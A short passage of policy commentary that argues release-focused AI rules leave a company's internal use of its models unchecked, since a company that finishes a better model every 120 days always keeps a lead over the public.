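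None of the three rules controls what the company does with the model before day 0 or with the unfiltered version afterwards. Lawfare similarly criticizes reviews that focus on releases, because some of the most serious future risks may come from a company's internal use. An expiry date doesn't solve this either. If the company finishes a better model every 120 days, each restriction ends just as the next begins, so its leaders always have a model that the public lacks. To limit that lead, outsiders would need to see how the company uses its models internally and have the authority to stop it.
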